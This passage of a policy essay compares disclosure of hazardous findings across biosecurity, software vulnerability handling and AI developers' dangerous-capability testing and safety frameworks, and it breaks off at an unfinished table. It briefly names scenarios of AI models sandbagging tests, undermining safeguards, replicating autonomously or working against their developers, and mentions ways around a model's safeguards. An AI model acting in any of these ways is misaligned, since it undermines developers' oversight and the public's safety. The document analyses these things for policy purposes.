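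The paper explains the weakness and the repair in general terms but omits the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds that material and decides who may see it. Applicants must identify themselves and explain what they want it for. Microsoft gave the organisation money to maintain this arrangement, and *Science* accepted the arrangement as a condition of publication. Alberts had asked for such a system thirteen years earlier, but the government had been unable to supply one.

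On the evidence so far, this is the most successful of the five decisions, and it had advantages the others lacked. The researchers knew who could fix the problem, and those people were few enough to contact. The fix was a software update, which takes months, whereas a new drug takes years. No public dispute drew attention to the weakness before publication. However, the fix helps only where suppliers screen, and American law did not require screening.

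*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that by 2030 Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers. It also wants "strategic ambiguity" by then, meaning that policies and disclosures should not make it easy to tell which suppliers might let a bad order through. The public can then learn how much of the market is protected without learning which suppliers are failing.

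### Where American policy stands

The rules on hazardous research have been unsettled since May 2025. A 2024 policy that combined the older rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

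| Policy | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research | Seven kinds of experiment, on listed agents only | Replaced |
| 2017 guidance | Funding of research on potential pandemic pathogens | Replaced |
| 2024 policy | Both of these subjects, in one system | Replaced |
| July 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Issued, but not yet fully in operation |
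| November 2026 DNA screening policy | DNA and synthesis machines bought by federally funded laboratories | Being phased in until October 2027 |

The July 2026 policy bans federal funding for research that seeks or is likely to produce any of the seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. Projects that only might produce one need a recommendation from a new independent review body. The U.S. Government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, although the seven outcomes closely follow those in the 2012 policy. Officials have dropped the list of agents. Lewis and colleagues had noticed that one could easily imagine hazardous research that fell outside it.

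Without the list, scientists find it harder to know whether the rules apply to them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thinks the government intends to discourage infectious disease research generally (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes both). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that stopping some of the research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

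The policy controls which experiments the government pays for and leaves most decisions about publication to others. It does count an information hazard among the harms that can make a project unacceptable, so reviewers may reject research because of what people would learn from it. Researchers may have to warn a journal before submitting a paper, and must describe their precautions if the journal asks. But the policy only invites journals to consider setting up special reviews, so an editor who received the milk paper today would still have to decide whether to print it, much as Alberts did.

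The independent body must publicly name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. Lipsitch had given the 2024 policy an A minus but complained that "the transparency is far from transparent", because the government would not tell the public much about the research it evaluated (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). Whether the annual reports improve on this will depend on how much officials remove from them.

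Much of this had not begun by late November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a guide to new rules for its researchers, said that projects the National Institutes of Health had already flagged would remain paused until the agency issued its own requirements. According to the 虎嗅网 article, 40 projects have been suspended since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

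The executive order had also called for a new framework on DNA screening within 90 days. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask what had happened to the framework. The new policy was released on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded laboratories will have to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the government will test, but that privately funded buyers are exempt. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt the American requirements anyway to keep access to the US market.

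Certification makes strategic ambiguity harder to maintain. Laboratories have to know which suppliers qualify, but a list of certified suppliers also offers a clue about which others might not screen their orders. The clue is weak as long as many uncertified suppliers also screen, which is one reason NTI's call for a law covering every supplier makes sense.

### What carries over to rankings

Removing technical detail, the standard remedy in biology, does little for a threat ranking. When the advisory board first considered the H5N1 papers, it proposed publishing the conclusions without the methods. A ranking has no methods of attack to remove, and consists of the kind of information the board was willing to publish, that something is possible and that experts take it seriously. An institute that defends its ranking by saying it contains no technical detail therefore leaves unanswered the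 harder objection that this information could itself be harmful.

A ranking also brings scattered concerns together and lends authority to some of them. Alberts's defence of the milk paper, that its facts were already on the web, would therefore apply to a ranking's entries but not to their order. Readers could examine the milk paper's calculations and call them alarmist, but they cannot do that with a rank published without reasons.

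A ranking, however, gives an attacker much less practical help than a paper that contains a protocol or a sequence. An attacker who learned from a published list that experts worried about bird flu would still have needed the technical knowledge of Fouchier's laboratory. Most entries in a ranking do not justify the precautions that biologists considered for the H5N1 research. The exceptions are entries that an ordinary reader could act on at once, such as voice cloning.

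Scientists and governments also have different motives. Scientists build careers on publication, so biology's safeguards mostly exist to slow them down. A government may prefer to keep a threat ranking secret because it could be embarrassing, so its reviewers should press for openness as well as caution. Reviewers should settle the rules before the experts start ranking. The H5N1 board had to consider papers whose main result was already public, and thirty workshop participants will not keep an alarming top-ranked threat secret for long either.

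There were good reasons to warn early about mirror life, but they don't apply to every entry in a ranking. The threat was years away, its potential creators were few and mostly well-meaning, and the field could still change direction easily. Fake calls to bank helplines meet none of these conditions, since criminals can make them today with software that anyone can obtain. For an entry that does meet the conditions, waiting for more certainty may mean missing the safest time to publish. The ranking's holder should still allow for the possibility that the threat will arrive sooner than expected. The estimate that mirror bacteria were a decade away dates from 2024, and faster research would shorten it.

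The screening paper is the better model for threats that exist now, provided someone can fix the weakness. Suppose the institute that studied voice cloning tested twenty banks and found that seven helplines accepted a cloned voice. It could tell the seven banks, give them six months to improve, and then publish the total without the names. Customers and regulators would learn that about a third of the helplines had been vulnerable, and a fraudster would not know which to call. That protection would disappear if the other thirteen banks advertised that they had passed.

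## What software vulnerability disclosure shows

The researchers who found the weakness in DNA-order screening borrowed their procedure from software security, where people have argued for more than thirty years about when to publish a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. Thousands of software flaws become public every year, and researchers can count the attacks that follow. They have therefore tested some claims that biologists could only debate, because biology has just a handful of disputed papers to learn from.

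### How the deadline arose

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw usually told the software's maker and waited for a *patch*, an update that removes it. Many makers were slow because customers did not know about the flaws and so did not complain. Some frustrated researchers turned to *full disclosure*, immediately publishing all the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, occasionally with working attack code. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) describes the dispute that followed. Supporters said that full disclosure pushed makers to release patches early, and opponents said that it left users defenceless until a patch was released.

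The compromise was for the finder to tell the maker privately but set a date for publication, which gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to do it by then. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of flaws, settled on 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and much of the industry followed. The second figure is twice the first, which suggests that neither was precisely calculated.

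In January 2015, Google kept to its disclosure deadline and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft complained that this might harm customers. Google then introduced a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had already scheduled a patch.

Publishing a flaw seems to make software makers patch it sooner. Arora, Telang and two colleagues studied this with records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. In the version they published in 2010, disclosure made makers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers also patched flaws faster when CERT was the one that disclosed them.

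Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no good data to support the stronger claim that public embarrassment makes companies write safer software in the first place. The patching study does not provide such data, since a company can patch quickly and keep writing flawed code.

### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a fairly typical procedure, with deadlines that apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027:

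1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. Anthropic then reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code, with a suggested patch where possible.
2. If the maintainers do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. Anthropic discloses the flaw when a patch comes out, or after 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 days for any other, whichever is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.
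4. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

If attackers are already using a software flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose it within seven days. Those attackers already know about the flaw, and users who learn of it can at least switch the program off.

The procedure allows time for maintainers to write the patch and then for users to install it. An institute that privately warned banks about cloned voices would also have to allow time for both steps, because a bank's head office might change its rules in a week but need months to retrain its call centre staff.

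### What happens to attacks after publication

To count attacks directly, Arora and colleagues used 14 *honeypots*, internet-connected computers with no legitimate use, so traffic matching a known attack was very unlikely to be innocent. Over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, they recorded attempts to exploit any of 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. At each observation, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

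Arora and colleagues compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. They reported that publishing a secret flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching a publicly known flaw removed 0.48.

These averages seem to rest on a sign error. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two observation periods in January 2003, but the table behind the averages records a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference. The corrected figures fit better with the paper's regression, which follows each flaw over time. In that regression, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day, and attacks rise by another 0.17 when a patch comes out.

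Attacks can increase after a patch because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. When software makers announced a flaw and released the patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when they announced the flaw alone. A defender can therefore reveal a weakness by repairing it, as the defender in Powell's model could by spending money on it.

A much larger study suggests that publication affects the timing of attacks more than their number. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws that their finders first reported to the software makers or security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as they explain in LSE Business Review. After full disclosure, attacks started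 sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders also acted faster, and that attackers moved on when their attempts stopped working.

The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. An attack in the first week can do more harm than one in the tenth because fewer computers are protected, and alerts record attempted attacks but don't measure the harm they do. Mitra and Ransbotham add that weaker and poorer parts of society may bear more of the burden, presumably because they are slower to protect themselves.

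They also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when many flaws were coming out at once. Attackers may choose moments when security staff are overstretched. If the same is true of other threats, an institute that publishes eighteen new threats on one day takes a greater risk than one that publishes them over a year, at least where the same few people have to respond to all of them.

### A public catalogue of flaws under attack

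The closest parallel to a published threat ranking is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began in November 2021. It lists flaws that attackers are already using. In its directive *BOD 22-01*, CISA also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date.

The catalogue exists because organisations have more flaws than they can fix. Many had been fixing them in order of severity, scored from 0 to 10 on a standard scale. But CISA cites a study of data going back to 2019, which found that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws. An organisation that ranked flaws by severity might therefore spend most of its time on severe ones that no attacker was using.

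According to Red Hat, a software company, CISA lists a flaw only if it has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and there is clear guidance on what to do about it. The compilers of a threat ranking could adopt the last condition and publish an entry only when they can tell defenders how to respond.

The catalogue in effect sorts flaws into two bands, listed and unlisted, and does not rank the ones it lists. CISA also marks flaws used in *ransomware* attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Readers can tell which flaws to fix first, but not which one worries CISA most.

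Organisations fix listed flaws faster. Bitsight, a security company, scanned the systems of more than a million organisations, and The Record reports that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in the catalogue and 621 days if it was not. Part of this gap exists because the flaws CISA lists tend to be more serious. Bitsight's *Slicing through CISA's KEV Catalog* compared flaws with the same severity rating and found that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times as fast as unlisted ones among those rated critical, and 1.7 times as fast among those rated high. Even these ratios probably overstate the catalogue's effect, because news of the attacks would have alarmed some organisations anyway, and flaws with clear guidance are easier to fix.

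Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that federal agencies, which had been ordered to act, fixed flaws 65% faster than other sectors. The agencies may already have been faster, but the difference is consistent with an order achieving more than a list. Britain's risk register, which no one had the power to enforce, did little to prepare departments for a pandemic. Orders also have limits, since organisations fixed only about 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline.

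Repair times cannot show whether the catalogue also attracts attackers. Every flaw in it was under attack before CISA listed it, so attacks might have increased even without the listing, and it would be hard to find equally exploited flaws that CISA left out for comparison. Groups already using a flaw learn nothing from seeing it listed, but a less skilled attacker could learn that it works in practice and, from the repair times, that many organisations will leave it open for months.

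The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS) is more like a threat ranking in one respect, because it forecasts attacks. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily estimate for each numbered flaw of the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the estimates from records of past attacks and features of the flaw, such as whether attack code is publicly available. A hospital with a small technical staff could, for example, fix every flaw with an estimate above 10% and every flaw in CISA's catalogue, since evidence of an actual attack should override a low forecast.

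Attackers can read these forecasts too, and might either follow them or avoid the flaws at the top, like the two attackers Brown and Cox imagined. FIRST can check its forecasts against recorded attacks every month and correct the model if attackers' habits change. Most compilers of threat rankings lack this advantage. The workshop that ranked AI crimes in 2019, for example, was looking fifteen years ahead.

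### More flaws than anyone can fix

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic published totals and a few examples but withheld the details of unfixed flaws.

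At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Techzine reports that they had requested this, partly because they did not want to become targets. But firms share much of their software, so a flaw that one partner found might also exist at thousands of companies outside the programme, which would not be told. US lawmakers raised similar concerns, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* mentions a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer to Anthropic's chief executive. In May Anthropic changed the terms so that, according to Quartz (2026), partners could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public at their own discretion, as long as they followed the usual standards of responsible disclosure.

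Private sharing suited the partners, who could fix their own systems and avoid attention, but they had much less reason to think about everyone else. A holder who shares a threat ranking with a select group should expect the same problem and decide at the start what the group may pass on.

Repairing the flaws was the larger difficulty. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Better-staffed organisations fixed many more flaws. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Even for Firefox, finding flaws was easier than dealing with them. In earlier work on the browser, Claude found fifty more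 ways to crash it in the time Anthropic took to confirm and report the first flaw.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The share of real flaws with a patch is probably higher, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and many of the rest may have been recent. But the figures leave out thousands of flaws that outside firms had confirmed and Anthropic had yet to report. For findings that are still secret, Anthropic publishes hash commitments, codes that will let it prove later what it knew and when.

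When defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair, publishing more threats does not produce more defences. It can even slow the important repairs by making them harder to pick out. A good ranking then becomes more valuable to defenders, as CISA's catalogue shows, and for the same reason more valuable to attackers.

The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to newly numbered software flaws, fell badly behind in early 2024. In April 2025, the contract funding the numbering system itself came within hours of lapsing. A hospital that uses severity scores or EPSS to decide what to fix depends on both systems. An institute that wants others to rely on its ranking should therefore think about who will pay to keep it up to date.

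Governments have also begun to demand early warning of flaws. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to notify a national computer-security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. Such a rule informs officials before the public, but it also gathers information about unpatched flaws in one place, where it would be valuable to an intruder.

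### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would give software makers less time before disclosing vulnerabilities. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 30 or 45.

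Both give the same main reason. A 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret that long, but a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and Anthropic says it is already seeing more of these rediscoveries. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time, which undermines an older argument for leaving flaws alone. Rescorla had reasoned that if software contains a great many flaws and two people rarely find the same one, finding and publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers.

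Attackers have also become faster at exploiting disclosed flaws. In the honeypot data from 2002 and 2003, the first attack came about two weeks after a patch. Of the flaws in CISA's figures, which cover only those that attackers went on to use, 42% were in use on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as roughly zero, because a model can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. If so, an organisation that takes 174 days to install a patch is exposed for nearly all of that time.

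The two policies differ on whether to withhold details once a patch exists. Project Zero used to withhold them for up to 30 more days but stopped, because Silvanovich thinks the delay only creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days, down from 45. If attackers can read the patch as easily as Silvanovich believes, the delay mainly keeps details from defenders who could use them to spot an intrusion. The delay is more useful for obscure software, whose patches fewer people examine.

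Disclosure policies also differ in how they treat severity. Anthropic gives makers less time for serious flaws, while Project Zero sets one deadline for everything it reports because it argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Threat rankings are different because a high rank can itself attract attackers. The most serious threats from a new technology are also often the slowest to defend against, so publishing them soonest would reveal them when defenders were least ready.

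Software makers consulted by Project Zero worried that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline would expose flaws they could not yet fix. They also worried that staff might rush to fix flaws with deadlines while neglecting worse ones without them, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because of these concerns. This gives large companies time to reorganise, but volunteer maintainers will still have only their spare time to fix flaws.

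Anthropic has struggled to keep its own 90-day deadline for publishing the flaws it finds. Within weeks of it launching a public record of its findings, the security company VulnCheck noticed ten that were still unpublished after 90 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Leniency may well have been right in each case, but software makers hurry only if they believe the finder will publish. An organisation that promises to release a threat ranking after a delay, such as a year, should choose a date it is willing to keep even if the defences are late.

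### What makes secrecy last

Software experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The law professor Peter Swire pointed out this contradiction in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list announcing his paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). The paper tries to work out when each saying is true.

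A hidden defence works best against the first attack. A pit covered with leaves will catch one intruder, but anyone who saw him fall will walk around it. In Swire's model, the value of secrecy therefore depends on how well the hidden defence stops the first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether defenders can change the defence in response. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that he rates such factors as high or low instead of giving them numbers.

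Software flaws rarely stay hidden, because attackers can try a program thousands of times with little effort or risk, learn from every failure and share the results. Disclosing the flaws also brings in programmers who can repair them. Secrecy is more useful for a minefield, where each attempt to cross can be fatal and outsiders have little to teach the army that laid it.

Secrecy can protect the order of a threat ranking better than it can protect the weaknesses behind it. A fraudster who rings a bank with a cloned voice finds out whether that bank is fooled, but not where the government ranked the fraud, so the ranking can stay secret until somebody leaks it. If the fraudster can ring twenty helplines in an afternoon, however, concealing which ones are vulnerable may protect the banks only briefly. Secrecy about a weakness is more useful when a failed attempt is expensive or leads to arrest.

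Swire concluded that computer and physical security do not differ in any logical or necessary way. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, called this "simply wrong". In his reply on the same list, he asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. The objection qualifies the model without defeating it, because defenders cannot adapt to attacks they fail to notice. For example, a bank may not learn that a voice was cloned until the real customer complains.

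### Threats without a patch

After 2004, researchers in other fields borrowed the software experts' case for openness. When OpenAI delayed the release of its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019, critics argued that attackers could build such a model anyway and that publishing one helps people prepare defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) accepts these arguments for most software flaws but argues that they often fail for AI research and biology.

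They argue that software is unusual because its defences are so good. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. By contrast, there is still no vaccine for HIV, so knowing more about how to make a similar virus would not necessarily help protect people. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths, who would have had to deal with the consequences, called him irresponsible.

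AI misuse is often harder still to repair because it takes advantage of ordinary human behaviour. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The scheme relied on people recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every call would be expensive, intrusive and prone to false alarms.

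They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish anyway. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want their whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. This complicates the earlier calculation of what would have happened without publication. That calculation should still include the chance that attackers discover a threat themselves, but the holder of a ranking should be wary of assuming that another institute will carelessly publish one. If another institute has already done so, there is nothing left to protect.

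In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted biology, where fixes are slow to make and hard to spread, with software, where they assumed patches were quick to make and easy to spread. That contrast has since narrowed for parts of software. The assumption still holds for a browser that updates itself, but many organisations take months to install a patch, and volunteers cannot keep up with the flaws that AI reports to them.

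### Which new threats can be patched

Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions can be applied to one threat at a time. A threat has something like a patch if a modest change would stop it and a few people can make that change for everyone.

| Threat | Who could fix it | How the fix would spread | Quick patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous DNA orders that pass screening | A few makers of screening software | Updates to suppliers | Yes, where suppliers screen |
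| Cloned voices accepted by a bank's helpline | The bank | A change to its identity checks | Yes |
| A way around the safeguards of an AI model that runs on its developer's servers | The developer | A change on those servers | Often, though a variation may still work |
| The same trick used on a model people have downloaded | Each person who has a copy | It would not reach anyone who refused it | No |
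| Drones flown at airports or oil facilities | Each site | New equipment | No cheap one when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote |
| Fake calls to relatives | Every family | New habits | No |

Coordinated disclosure suits the first three entries because someone can be told about the weakness and act on it before the public hears. The two AI entries show how much can depend on how a technology is distributed. A developer may be able to fix a weakness in a model it controls, but not the same weakness in a model that people can copy.

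Some threats can be only partly patched. Broadcasters can secure their alert systems against fake emergency announcements within months, but nobody can stop the same recordings from circulating on social media. The institute that studied voice cloning could wait for broadcasters to secure their systems and then publish the entry with advice on how to check whether an announcement is real.

Delaying disclosure of fake calls to relatives by 90 days would achieve nothing, because no one would use that time to write a patch. The best available defence is for families to agree on a question that only they can answer, and they will do that only if somebody tells them about the calls.

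## What AI developers publish and withhold about dangerous capabilities

An AI developer can often fix a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers, but first it has to find out whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. It tests for this with *dangerous-capability evaluations* and publishes some of the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. No developer can test for everything, so the largest ones have written safety frameworks that set out which dangers they take most seriously. These frameworks are coarse threat rankings that anyone can read.

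### Safety frameworks as rankings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two tiers. The upper tier, called Tracked Categories, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests its models for these capabilities and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a level it calls High, and still stronger ones at Critical. The lower tier, called Research Categories, covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. These are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

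A danger enters the upper band of OpenAI's framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Extreme severity therefore cannot make up for a lack of plausibility, much as a high sum could not make up for a low one in the 2019 workshop's ranking of AI crimes.

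Measurability is an odd condition for a threat ranking because it depends on how good the tests are, not on how bad the danger is. A capability could be likely and disastrous but stay in the lower band because nobody knows how to test for it. A reader who took the bands as a ranking of danger might wrongly conclude that OpenAI thinks nuclear weapons would do less harm than cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built around scenarios that include AI systems working against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation.

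All three companies include biological weapons and automated AI research on their lists, but they disagree about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, preferring to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published their lists, outsiders could not see this disagreement or ask either company to defend its choice.

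Categories this broad would hardly give an attacker a new idea. An announcement that a particular model has reached a threshold is more informative. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Attackers learned that a powerful tool existed but could not use it, while security teams got some warning. Rival developers also learned how far OpenAI had got.

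Published thresholds also let readers notice when a company changes them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be sensible, since "significantly help" is vague, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also avoid crossing one by rewriting it, without making its models safer. If the framework were secret, outsiders could not ask which had happened.

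### What developers keep back

Developers disclose much less detail within these broad categories. They commonly withhold four kinds, each of which poses a different risk if published and has a different drawback if withheld.

| Withheld detail | How publishing it could do harm | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Some contain hazardous knowledge, and future models could learn the answers | Whether the test is difficult and relevant |
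| The steps of a harmful task that a model helps with | Attackers would learn which obstacles AI has removed | How close the model comes to making an attack possible |
| Elicitation methods | Attackers could use them to get more out of the model | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Attackers could exploit them | Whether the company's risk rating is too low |

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by writing better prompts, giving it tools or letting it try many times. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers elicited it poorly, and readers cannot tell which without knowing the testers' methods.

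The case for secrecy is strongest for the steps of a harmful task. Lewis and colleagues argued that the information that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and a list of the steps where a model helps would show attackers which hard-to-find information they no longer need to discover themselves. A company can still describe the kind of thinking it tested. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) cites the Claude Opus 4 system card, which describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but does not make clear whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Anthropic could have disclosed this without naming any of the steps.

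### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators introduced in 2025. Each question describes a problem in a laboratory procedure, and the test-taker has to identify what went wrong. In SecureBio's recommended format, a model gets credit only if it picks out every correct statement from a list.

The designers had to make the test relevant to weapons without explaining how to make them. They left out explicitly hazardous material and focused on practical troubleshooting, which a well-meaning virologist also needs. They also kept the full set of questions off the open internet. This protects against misuse and stops models from memorising the answers during training, which would make the scores meaningless.

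Readers can learn a lot from the results of a test they cannot see. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with an AI model called Beam, gives results for the 107 of the test's 279 questions that do not require images. Human experts scored 21.1% on those 107, so readers can compare the model with people who do this work. Readers can also work out that if a model answered half of the 107 correctly, its score would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points either way, so a three-point lead over a rival would mean very little.

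The same reader has to take the designers' word that the test's answers are right and that its questions resemble problems a weapon-maker would face. The reader also cannot tell whether leaving out the explicitly hazardous material made the test easier or harder than the real task. Beam's developers are careful to describe the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory supports that caution.

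Beam's report also covers the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which deals with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. That selection is close to a threat ranking. A developer can publish a model's score on such a test without publishing the selection, so the public learns whether models are improving without revealing to attackers which pathogens the experts picked.

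Small details of a test can change its result. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on an early version of the virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer to each question. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could register. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a reader of the system card would have concluded that the newer model knew no more virology than the older one.

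### A standard for reporting hazardous tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society, and chose 28 criteria. These cover what a test measures, how its designers wrote and marked it, how testers elicited the model's best performance, how well the model and human experts did, and what the developer concluded. For each criterion, a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing.

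Several of the standard's criteria deal with hazardous detail. A developer should print at least one sample question but may black out the dangerous parts. The standard's invented example omits the pathogen, the modification and the laboratory steps. The remaining text shows that the question requires a long, detailed procedure and is about as difficult as the average question in the test. Readers can use this to judge whether the test is demanding, without seeing anything that would help an attacker.

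If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. It loses no points for doing so. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the same for elicitation methods, because publishing them might help attackers or commercial rivals.

The standard also calls for developers to decide what a score would mean before they run the test. For example, a developer might register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, and that a higher score would be weak evidence that the model has it. Registering this requires no hazardous information, and it prevents the developer from playing down the test's importance after seeing an alarming score.

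STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a badly designed test completely. That description would, however, let readers see the test's flaws.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked at every chemical and biological test in each card.

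| System card | Best-reported test: criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
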